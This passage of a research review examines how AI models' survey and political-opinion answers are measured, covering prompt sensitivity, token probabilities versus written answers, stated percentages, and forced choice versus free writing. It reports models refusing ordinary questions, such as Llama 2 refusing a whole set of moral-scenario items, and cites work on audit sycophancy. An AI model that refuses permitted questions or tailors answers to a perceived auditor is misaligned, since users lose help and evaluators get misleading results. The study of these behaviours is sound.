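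The layout of the prompt can matter more than its words. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three factual quizzes and three sets of opinion or value questions, one of them from the World Values Survey. For each question and type of prompt change, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the most common answer. A share of 1 means the answer never changed.

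| Change to the prompt | Factual quizzes | Opinion and value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Instruction paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |

Kamal and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms hardly changed the answers to opinion or quiz questions. Changing the spacing, separators, capital letters and arrangement of the prompt moved about a quarter of the answers to opinion questions away from the usual one, twice the share for quizzes. When the options were reordered, consistency was 0.485 for quizzes and 0.328 for opinions. The quiz figure is surprisingly low, since modern models answer most of those questions correctly, so both figures may partly reflect letters that moved along with the options. The paper doesn't name the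 versions of the models used, so it is hard to say how far the results apply to the best current ones.

### How consistent are models across paraphrases?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models give stable answers to value questions. Some of the disagreement comes from how they define "stable".

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, 249 questions from the World Values Survey. They wrote eight prompts for each question, varying how they numbered the questions, how they presented the options ("1: Trust completely" or "1 represents Trust completely") and the order of the prompt's parts. Although they deliberately kept these changes small, 56.3% of the questions drew inconsistent answers across the eight prompts. On 95.5% of the questions, however, more than half of the answers fell on one option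 or its immediate neighbors.

The first figure comes from a strict test, which a question fails if even one of the eight prompts produces a different answer. The second comes from a very lenient test. On a yes-or-no question, the two options are neighbors, so any set of answers passes. On a four-point scale, an inner option and its neighbors cover three of the four choices, so even random answers would pass more often than not. A more informative result in between is that at least six of the eight prompts produced the same answer on 68.1% of the questions.

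Liu, Maturi and colleagues use the average of the eight answers as the model's final response. This is reasonable when the answers are close together, but when they are far apart, the average can be an opinion the model never gave. For example, four answers of 2 and four of 9 on a ten-point scale average 5.5. On 45 questions, fewer than four prompts produced the most common answer. Averaging is least trustworthy on these questions, which include some about economic equality and sexual freedom.

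Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, present the best evidence that models answer consistently when questions are reworded. They had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial and some not, with several paraphrases of each question, for a total of about 8,000 including translations. One question is "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?", and a paraphrase of it begins "In your view". They mainly tested GPT-4o and open models with at least 34 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 70B.

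The researchers measured how far the probabilities a model gave the answer letters for different paraphrases lay from their common center. A score of 0 means no change, and a model that completely reversed its answer on a two-option question would score about 0.46. The large models were at least as consistent as 81 people who answered every paraphrase of a question on controversial US topics. The models were also fairly consistent when the questions were translated between English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but there was no human comparison for translations.

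The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. A person gives one answer to each paraphrase, so switching from "yes" to "no" counts as a complete reversal. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45%, its top answer also switches, but its distribution barely changes.

The same feature could help explain why base models were usually more consistent than their tuned versions. A model that gives "yes" and "no" nearly equal probabilities will look consistent whatever the question. Llama 3 was an exception for paraphrases, where the tuned version was more consistent.

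Moore and colleagues compared answers to different questions about the same topic and found that Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. It was perfectly consistent on women's rights but almost as inconsistent as possible on euthanasia. People's consistency varied by topic in much the same way. Some inconsistency is sensible, since a person can consider euthanasia immoral and still want it to be legal. For GPT-4o, the gap between controversial and uncontroversial topics was only about 17%.

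Earlier studies that found models inconsistent, including one that paraphrased prompts for the Political Compass Test, mostly used smaller models, which probably explains part of the inconsistency. The kind of change also matters. Moore and colleagues reworded short, clear questions, most of which had two possible answers, and didn't change the layout. Kamal and colleagues' results also suggest that rewording reduces consistency less than rearranging the prompt does.

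*Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 study of how to evaluate generative AI, reports that models sometimes gave different distributions of answers depending on whether "God" was capitalized or whether "organisation" was spelled with an *s* or a *z*.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question and combines the answers into one distribution to even out the effects of wording.

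Combining results across paraphrases of a question gives a steadier figure, but the spread among them is worth publishing too. If one wording gives 80% support for a policy and another gives 40%, reporting only the 60% average hides the most important result, which is that the wording changed support by 40 percentage points.

### Middle options, "Don't know" and longer scales

Changing the answer options can shift a model's opinion distribution even when the question stays the same. Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option to a four-point scale, and all the models they tested moved toward the center. On a question about family, for example, they put "Neutral" between "Rather important" and "Not very important."

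Undecided people also choose a middle option when they can, so this shift is not necessarily a fault. But it complicates scoring, because the people in the original survey never had that option. In the gun example, the model gave 55% to "A great deal" and 45% to "A fair amount", and scored 0.78 against the invented public. Suppose a new middle option took the whole 45%. If a researcher dropped the middle answers and normalized the rest, "A great deal" would have 100% and the score would be 0.63. Dividing the middle answers equally between "A fair amount" and "Not too much" would give 0.86. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because of how the researcher treated the middle answers.

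A "Don't know" option can show that a model is avoiding a subject. Even with the original wording, 91.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers about elections were either "Don't know" or invalid. Rupprecht and colleagues suspect that its developer had restricted the model's answers on the topic. Without the option, some of those refusals might turn into answers that look like opinions.

Most of the models Rupprecht and colleagues tested were less stable on longer scales, with Gemini-1.5-Pro the main exception. Their test counted only exact matches, which are less likely by chance when there are more options. But *Measuring the Machine* also reports problems with long scales, using a different method. In its pilot tests, models had to divide probability among the options, and on ten-point scales the results were noisy and failed basic validity checks.

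This is a bigger problem for the World Values Survey than for OpinionQA. As Libovický notes, the World Values Survey most often uses a scale from 1 to 10, while many of Pew's questions have only four or five options. Researchers could merge the ten points into fewer groups for both the model and the public, but the merged human figures would be approximate, because people might answer differently if they had only four options.

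Software now makes these checks fairly easy. *QSTN* (2025) describes a toolkit that can automatically paraphrase questions, remove "Don't know", add a middle option and reverse the answers. A version with a few typos, as in Tjuatja and colleagues' study, would also be useful. If typos change a model's answers as much as a leading question does, the researcher has no good reason to interpret the leading question's effect as human-like.

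## How an answer is read off the model

OpinionQA reads a model's opinion from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. Researchers can also count the answers a model writes, force it to write one of the listed options, or ask it to state percentages. The same model can produce very different opinion distributions under these methods, partly because they measure different things.

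### Four ways to get a distribution

The costs in the table are for asking OpinionQA's 1,498 questions with the options in one order. Where the researcher has to count answers, the costs are for 50 replies per question.

| Method | What the prompt asks for | What comes out | What temperature does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | One letter | A probability for each letter | Sharpens or flattens the probabilities | 1,498 queries of one token |
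| Repeated written answers | An answer in the model's own words | Replies to sort into the options and count | Makes the replies more or less varied | 74,900 replies, plus the sorting |
| Restricted output | One of the listed options, which software enforces | One valid answer per query, to count | Makes the choices more or less varied | 74,900 short replies |
| Stated percentages | A percentage for each option | A full distribution, written as text | May change which numbers the model writes | 1,498 short replies |

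Counting replies gives only a rough estimate of how often a model chooses an option. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error with 50 replies is about 7 percentage points, so two batches of 50 from the same unchanged model can easily differ by 10 points.

Temperature controls how varied a model's output is. The software raises each token's probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and scales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model in the gun example picks "A great deal" 55% of the time and "A fair amount" 45%. At 0.5 the split becomes 60 to 40, and at 0 the model always picks "A great deal". A study that samples answers at temperature 0 will therefore get the same answer every time, even when the letter probabilities are nearly tied.

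Raising the temperature adds little to options that start with almost no probability. At a temperature of 2, "Not too much" and "Not at all" still have a combined probability of less than 0.2%. At 5, they have about 4% and 3%. A researcher can apply such a high temperature to the four letters alone, but a model writing whole replies at that temperature would probably produce gibberish, because thousands of other unlikely tokens would gain probability too.

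To restrict the output, the software gives zero probability to any token that can't continue one of the listed options. Every reply is then valid, but the result doesn't show how likely the model was to write something else, such as a refusal. Normalized letter probabilities have the same limitation.

Letters are useful because the first word of an answer often can't identify the option. On the gun question, two options begin with "A" and two with "Not". But letters can be ambiguous too. A model may put probability on the token "A" because it is about to write out "A fair amount", and the researcher would credit that probability to option A, "A great deal".

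### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Letter probabilities describe only the first token of a reply, and a chatbot often begins with a word other than an answer letter. Suppose a model puts 0.95 of its probability on "Sure", 0.03 on C, 0.01 on A, and 0.005 each on B and D. Normalizing over the four letters gives C 60%, but the model will nearly always begin with "Sure" and may well go on to choose A.

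Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability differs from the option chosen in the model's written answer. They gave 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. To identify the option chosen in each written answer, the researchers trained a classifier on replies they had labeled by hand. The classifier was right 99% of the time, while searching for a letter followed by a period was right 55% of the time.

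The two readings disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number remained when refusals were excluded. Telling the models to start their answers with a single letter reduced the mismatches for five of the six models but did not eliminate them.

Showing the models a dummy question with the answer C made most models' first-token answers match their written answers less often. Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. The dummy question came from OpinionQA's own test of added instructions, so the example's letter may have affected some of those results too.

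Written answers can also be poor evidence of an opinion. When one model was asked whether hunting was a reason it owned a gun, it chose "Major reason" and explained that the question listed hunting as a valid reason. Another reply gave both "A little more positively" and "A lot more positively" as answers.

### Are written answers more stable?

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers also change less when the prompt changes. They used MMLU, the set of exam questions that Zheng and colleagues had used to study letter preferences. The last two columns of the table show how much the answers varied when the researchers reordered the options, measured as entropy in bits. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes and 2 if the answers are spread evenly over four options.

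| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Variation, first token | Variation, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The more often a model's first-token and written answers disagreed, the more accurate the written answers were compared with the first-token ones. For the three models with high mismatch rates, written answers were also more stable when the researchers added typos or swapped words. Adding three options ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know") changed up to nearly 70% of the first-token answers in the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and far fewer of the written ones. In Mistral, both kinds of answer changed about a quarter of the time.

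In Llama 2 7B and Gemma, written answers also favored particular letters less than first-token answers did, even after the first-token answers were corrected with PriDe, the method that divides out a letter preference. Part of a chatbot's apparently strong letter preference may therefore come from reading the wrong token. Llama 2 begins its replies with a space and Gemma usually begins with "Answer:", so the researchers also tried reading a later token. This helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable.

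Refusals make some of these results look better than they are. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in one MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, so it got a perfect score for avoiding letter bias there. On OpinionQA, the same model had an entropy of 0.41 for written answers and 1.19 for first tokens, but it refused about half the questions, and reordering the options doesn't change a refusal. Refusals can't explain the whole advantage of written answers, though, because Gemma rarely answered outside the listed options and its written answers were still much more stable than its first-token answers.

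Mixtral was an exception on OpinionQA, where its written answers varied more than its first-token answers. The models in both studies are now old, and the results for Mistral suggest that the choice of reading matters less for a model that reliably starts with a letter when told to. A researcher can check whether the choice matters for a particular model by generating full replies to only a sample of the questions. Reporting the temperature would also help, because Wang, Ma and colleagues found that raising it made answers less consistent but lowered the rates of refusal and mismatch.

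### Asking for percentages

A model can also state a whole distribution in one reply, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares this method with letter probabilities and with a third method, in which the model writes a sequence of 30 answers, in the form "ABBBAAB", as if sampling 30 people.

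In the first test, the prompt told the model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. When the model instead gave percentages or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips, the results were much closer to that bias.

The main test used 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA, and new data on how likely people were to read each of 235 books. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included that group's answers to five similar questions. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

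| Model | Letter probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | not tested | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 0.309 | 0.254 |

All three models with letter probabilities scored worse than an even spread over the options (0.363), while every model's stated percentages scored better. Changing only the output format moved GPT-4 from last place to second.

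Some of the sequences' disadvantage is noise, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would on average be 0.115 away from it. Each model also generates each letter with the earlier ones in its context, so the 30 answers are not independent.

Meister and colleagues also flattened the letter probabilities, using the temperature that brought them closest to the human answers. GPT-4's distance from those answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273, which suggests that its letter probabilities contained useful information but were too concentrated. This is a best case, since someone predicting an unknown poll would have no human answers to tune with. Llama 3's distance fell only to 0.469, even though a high enough temperature produces an even spread, which scores 0.363. The search probably didn't include temperatures that high.

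People who guessed the percentages for OpinionQA and the books had an average distance of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers don't find GPT-4's lower distance very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

Later studies have mostly adopted stated percentages for tuned models. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on SimBench and found that stated percentages scored higher than letter probabilities for every tuned model they checked. Many of the letter-probability scores were far below zero, which is the score for an even spread across the answer options. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also uses stated percentages, citing Meister and colleagues' results.

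### Eight methods on four surveys

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers to questions from four surveys. Three of the surveys asked people how they had voted, in the US election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025. The fourth, one of the Pew polls behind OpinionQA, supplied seven questions on social change. The comparison covers eight open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families, with the two Qwen models run both with and without reasoning.

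Each prompt described one real respondent and told the model to predict that person's answer as a political scientist would. The researchers then averaged the predictions within groups, such as women or residents of one state, and compared each average with the group's real answers.

The first four columns of numbers show how each method changed the distance from the human answers, compared with first-token probabilities. Negative numbers are improvements. The Pew column uses the Wasserstein distance and the others use total variation distance, so the sizes are comparable only within a column. The last column shows how well the answers of the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters) agreed when the researchers reversed the options or added letters to them. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

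| Method | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 | Pew 2021 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| The same, with only valid tokens allowed | +0.105 | +0.044 | −0.069 | +0.008 | 0.53 |
| Probabilities after "My answer is" | +0.049 | −0.120 | −0.202 | +0.002 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 | +0.012 | 0.74 |
| Restricted choice after reasoning | +0.061 | −0.197 | −0.312 | −0.010 | 0.69 |
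| Stated percentages | −0.028 | −0.219 | −0.296 | −0.016 | 0.60 |
| Free text, then sorted into one option | +0.072 | −0.174 | −0.306 | −0.001 | 0.76 |
| Free text, then turned into percentages | +0.038 | −0.216 | −0.319 | −0.006 | 0.69 |

Stated percentages came closest to the human distributions in three of the four surveys, although their advantage over first-token probabilities in the US election was not statistically significant. In the 2025 German election, four methods were within 0.023 of each other. Restricted choice best predicted individuals' answers in all three elections, and restricted choice after reasoning did best on the Pew questions.

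Reversing the options or adding letters had little effect on average accuracy, but the answers for individual respondents often changed, especially when they were read from first-token probabilities. Supplying the words "My answer is" barely improved agreement, even though it should prevent a mismatch caused by a preamble, so preambles are only part of the problem with token probabilities.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token methods. For those methods, the researchers instructed the model to respond only with "the most probable answer option", while for stated percentages they requested a probability for each option. A model that follows the first instruction well should put nearly all its probability on one answer, even if it could predict that people like the respondent are divided. Restricted choice used the same instruction and still did well in the German surveys, partly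 because the researchers averaged over many different respondents, which can produce a realistic distribution for a group even if each prediction is a single confident answer.

### Three quantities that can look the same

One of the Pew questions that Meister and colleagues discuss asks whether believing in God is important for being a good person. Among respondents, 54.8% said it was important and 45.2% said it was not. A chart that shows a model at 55% and 45% on this question could mean any of the following:

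- **Uncertainty within a reply:** when the model is about to choose, it gives "Important" a probability of 0.55.
- **Variation across replies:** in 100 separate replies, the model chooses "Important" 55 times.
- **An estimate of the public:** the model writes that 55% of Americans would choose "Important".

The first two match, apart from sampling error, if the model answers with a single letter at a temperature of 1. They differ once the model writes something before the letter, because its answer then depends on those words. At temperature 0, the answers no longer vary, but the probabilities the model computes stay the same.

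A model can be certain about how the public answered a question even when the public is divided. Suppose it has learned that 55% of people in a poll answered "Important" and 45% gave the other answer. If asked for percentages, it should answer 55 and 45. If asked which answer is more common, it should put nearly all its probability on "Important". Its letter probabilities would then look like a failure to represent a divided public, even though the model had learned the exact split.

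A model that gives each of two answer letters a probability of 0.50 can seem to reflect public disagreement even if it has learned nothing about the question. Another model might always write "Not important" when asked directly and still estimate the public's answers correctly.

The success of stated percentages therefore shows that models contain more information about public opinion than their letter probabilities suggest. Letter probabilities could still be a sound measure of what a model answers by default, because the two prompts set different tasks. Stated percentages are the natural choice for predicting a poll. To find out what users will read, it is better to count written answers generated at the temperature users get.

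Questions that people disagree about more may also be harder for models. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compares people's and models' judgments of how likely various inferences are. Models reasoned at greater length about items on which people's judgments varied more, and the correlation was highest for Gemini 3, at 0.50. The items were not opinion questions, however, and the length of a model's reasoning is at most a hint that a question is divisive, not a measure of what share of people hold each view.

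### Models that reason first or hide their probabilities

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, which changes what a letter probability means, because the reasoning has often determined the answer before the model reaches the letter. Suppose a model reasons through the same question ten times and gives A a probability of 0.99 in six replies and 0.01 in the other four. Each reply looks almost certain, but the average probability of A is about 0.60. To get a meaningful distribution, a researcher has to generate many replies and either average their letter probabilities or count their final answers.

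Reasoning hasn't made simulated survey answers reliably better. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they turned it on in the Qwen 3 models. In SimBench, where the models state percentages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a 4,000-token reasoning budget, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues suggest that deliberation leads models to predict that people will be more rational than they are. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that prompting models to reason step by step gave much the same answers as asking directly.

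Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, counted sampled answers and found that reasoning made models match human answers slightly less well. They had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans chose instant noodles under 12 promotions. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.264 without reasoning, 0.286 with free reasoning and 0.290 with structured reasoning. They suspect that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows the range of its answers.

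A baseline that ignored the promotions was also closer than any of the ten models to people's answers about how many packs to buy. Its Wasserstein distance was 0.641, against 1.467 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the baseline consisted of the pooled human answers from the same experiment, which nobody would have before running it. Several models did much better than the baseline at predicting which brand people chose.

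Many closed models no longer provide letter probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though the user could still get some logprobs from GPT-5.1. According to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread there, the restriction goes back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, lists temperature among the settings that reasoning models don't support.

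Some of OpenAI's models accept these settings when the user turns reasoning off. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, says users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Support varies by model, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page, so a researcher may not be able to repeat an OpinionQA study on the next version of the same product.

Researchers can still use all four methods on open models, because they can run the software themselves. With a closed reasoning model, they can count written answers, restrict the output where the developer's software allows it, or ask for percentages. Counting requires the most output. Fifty replies to each OpinionQA question in both the usual and reversed orders come to 149,800 replies, or about 75 million tokens if each reply uses 500 tokens of reasoning. Asking for percentages would take 2,996 replies, but it would measure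 the model's estimate of public opinion rather than the answers it gives users.

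## What changes when the model is not forced to choose

People who ask a chatbot about gun control rarely give it four lettered answers and tell it to pick one, but survey benchmarks do something close to that. Some of their prompts contain a forced choice, an instruction that the model must pick one of the listed options. OpinionQA's standard prompt lacks this instruction, but its main score counts only the substantive answers. Either way, a model that would normally set out both sides of an issue ends up with a position on the scale. Researchers have to let the same model answer more freely to find out whether that position predicts what it tells users.

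### The Political Compass Test without a forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, did this with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website scores the answers on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The test isn't a professional opinion poll, and critics doubt its theoretical basis, but its format is much like OpinionQA's.

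The researchers first reviewed earlier work and found 12 papers that had given the test to a language model. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. One paper described this as giving the model freedom to show its inherent biases. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three checked whether changing the prompt changed the results.

Röttger and colleagues then gave the 62 statements and their options to ten models without telling them to choose. The models, all now old, were three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B, the Mistral-based Zephyr, and two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An answer counted as valid if it picked a single option. Zephyr and three of the four OpenAI models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one. Llama 2 13B gave a valid answer 45% of the time, and a version of Mistral had the highest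 rate, 76%. GPT-3.5's published positions on the political compass therefore depended almost entirely on researchers requiring it to choose.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them, the model wrote that it could not have opinions. Even so, 63 of the 100 presented arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side, while only 6 were outright refusals. An invalid answer is therefore not necessarily neutral, since a user who reads past the disclaimer in one of the 22 one-sided answers still gets an argument for one position.

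Firmer instructions affected the models very differently. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, and one version of Mistral always did. GPT-4 hardly ever complied, however firm the wording. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the instructions became firmer. A forced-choice comparison can therefore leave out models that rarely comply, or include them based on a few unusual answers.

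### New wording, then no options

Röttger and colleagues next kept the forced choice and changed only the question that introduced each statement, using ten versions with nearly the same meaning. They tested Mistral 7B v0.1 and the newer version of GPT-3.5, which had given the most valid answers. When they asked for Mistral's "perspective", it scored −3.6 on the economic scale and −5.2 on the social scale, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. When they asked how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election.

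Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant in all ten versions. The test supports the claim that their forced answers lean left and libertarian, but not a claim about how far they lean.

The researchers then removed the options and asked the same two models to give their opinion on each statement in a text such as a blog post. They again used ten versions of the request. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and matched the researchers' labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 62 statements received conflicting answers.

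| Kind of conflict | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with one wording and disagreed with another, multiple choice | 14 | 23 |
| Agreed with one wording and disagreed with another, written answers | 10 | 13 |
| Mostly agreed in multiple choice, mostly disagreed in writing | 23 | 19 |
| Mostly disagreed in multiple choice, mostly agreed in writing | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows apply a strict test, since one contrary answer in ten counts as a conflict. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, where a trivial change can flip a near tie. The third row's result is harder to explain away because it compares majorities. On roughly a third of the statements, the multiple-choice answer was the opposite of what the model usually wrote.

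All of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement, which random instability would be unlikely to produce. The researchers labeled a sample of 200 written answers by hand, and 79% disagreed with the statement. The models may have tended to agree when given options, or to disagree when writing opinion pieces, but the experiment can't separate the two tendencies.

The written answers also looked more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. Free writing may not be revealing the model's real politics, though. A model can switch to disagreement only on statements it had agreed with, so one that had mostly agreed with left-wing economic statements would move right even if it started disagreeing with everything. The balance of the questionnaire also affects the result. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026),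 someone who mildly agrees with every statement on the Political Compass Test ends up slightly to the right.

A more important limit on the comparison is that the requests for written answers also told the models to take a clear stance by agreeing or disagreeing. The experiment removed the list of options but still required a choice, so it doesn't show how often these models would have taken a side without being told to.

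### Reasons to force a choice, and reasons not to

The best argument for forced choice is that it makes a model's answers comparable with those of Pew's respondents. If a model responds to every question with a balanced essay, researchers have no percentages to compare with the human ones. Forced choice is also suited to simulating individual respondents, as Ahnert and colleagues found for voters.

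OpinionQA also takes far less computation than *IssueBench*, a test of free writing described below. OpinionQA needs only one token per question, whereas *IssueBench* collected about 3.2 million texts from each model and used another model to classify every one.

Forcing a choice can also reveal a bias that abstaining would hide. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports tests of social bias with and without a neutral option. Models used the option when they had it, but the imbalance in their other answers rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points. A model's abstention rate was also a poor predictor of how lopsided its other answers were.

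Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes when forced to choose doesn't justify conclusions about the model. Tam (2026) develops the point in *The Neutral Mask*. A model that must agree or disagree with "The government should regulate corporations more" cannot reply that there are good arguments on both sides. A left-leaning result could mean that the model favors left-wing policies, or only that its fallback answers happen to match them on these questions.

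Tam had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B continue 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model often wrote like a campaigner, for example calling access "a right, not a privilege". The instruction-tuned model described abortion as a complex topic and listed arguments for and against. It wrote neutral text for all 84 openings, although some, including one about cooking steak, had little to do with politics. Tam concludes that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artifact of the forced-choice format.

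If a model consistently gives left-leaning answers when it can't hedge, users who tell it to stop hedging may well get the same answers, so calling the forced-choice result an "artifact" is too dismissive. But most users don't tell it that, and the forced answer doesn't show how often the model would have taken a side on its own.

### Neutrality and refusal as answers

Adding a single neutral option to the list would not capture the different ways a model can stay neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) distinguishes refusing, steering away from the question, and presenting all the reasonable views. Presenting the views teaches the user something about the issue, which a refusal does not. In OpinionQA, the nearest option to any of these is "Refused".

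A middle option isn't a good substitute either. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research on human surveys in which people chose the middle both when they held a moderate view and when they were undecided. Middle options improved the data on subjects where many people are truly neutral but made it worse on polarizing subjects. Many of the most important questions in this field are about polarizing subjects.

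Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models may decline to choose. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, has the same main title as the study of Asian publics mentioned earlier. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, drawing the pairs from a list of 16 that included truthfulness and privacy. The models also had to choose an action in dilemmas where such values conflict. The researchers ranked the values from each set of answers, then calculated how well each model's two rankings agreed.

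When the models could answer "Equal preference" or "Depends" to the direct questions, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Leaving those answers out improved the agreement between rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 while it still had to choose in the dilemmas. This suggests that forced answers mix real priorities with arbitrary picks, and that a neutral option helps filter out the arbitrary ones.

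When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. The researchers had discarded the neutral answers, which often left too few answers to rank 16 values reliably, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the models contradicted themselves. The drop does show that researchers who allow neutral answers need a score that counts them.

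Refusal rates also depend on the prompt. In *Think Again!* (2025), OpenAI's GPT models refused most often when asked directly for an opinion and much less often when told to reason first.

### What models write when users ask for help

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, studied how chatbots help with writing, which is a common use. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates from real requests in five collections of chatbot conversations. A typical template is "write a blog about" followed by an issue. Each issue came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which makes about 2.49 million possible prompts. For their own tests they used 1,000 of the templates, eight models from 2024 and five replies per prompt. Llama 3.1 70B rated each text on a five-point scale from entirely favorable to entirely unfavorable, with a separate label for refusals.

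Although the neutral prompts asked for no opinion, every model had a clear default on at least 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its texts on an issue had the same rating. Refusals were very rare. GPT-4o-mini's default was neutral on 69 issues and leaned one way on 111. Most people would want some of this leaning, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies. But GPT-4o-mini also consistently wrote in favor of gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions, on which Americans disagree, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion.

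For 20 of the issues, the researchers had answers from Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a website where people volunteer their views. They scored each issue by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favor, on a scale from −1 to 1. The models were closer to Democrats on all but three issues, with an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On some issues, the models were further left than either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5.

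This result, which appeared without any forced choice, fits the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's larger tuned models. The two findings agree only in general direction, because the models and issues were different and iSideWith's volunteers are not a representative sample. Even so, the questionnaire format is unlikely to explain the whole lean.

AI companies have built their own open-ended tests, which answer a different question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

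- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- amplifying the user's emotional language
- dismissing the user's view
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The first three were the most common. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. Strongly worded liberal prompts made the models' answers less balanced than strongly worded conservative ones did.

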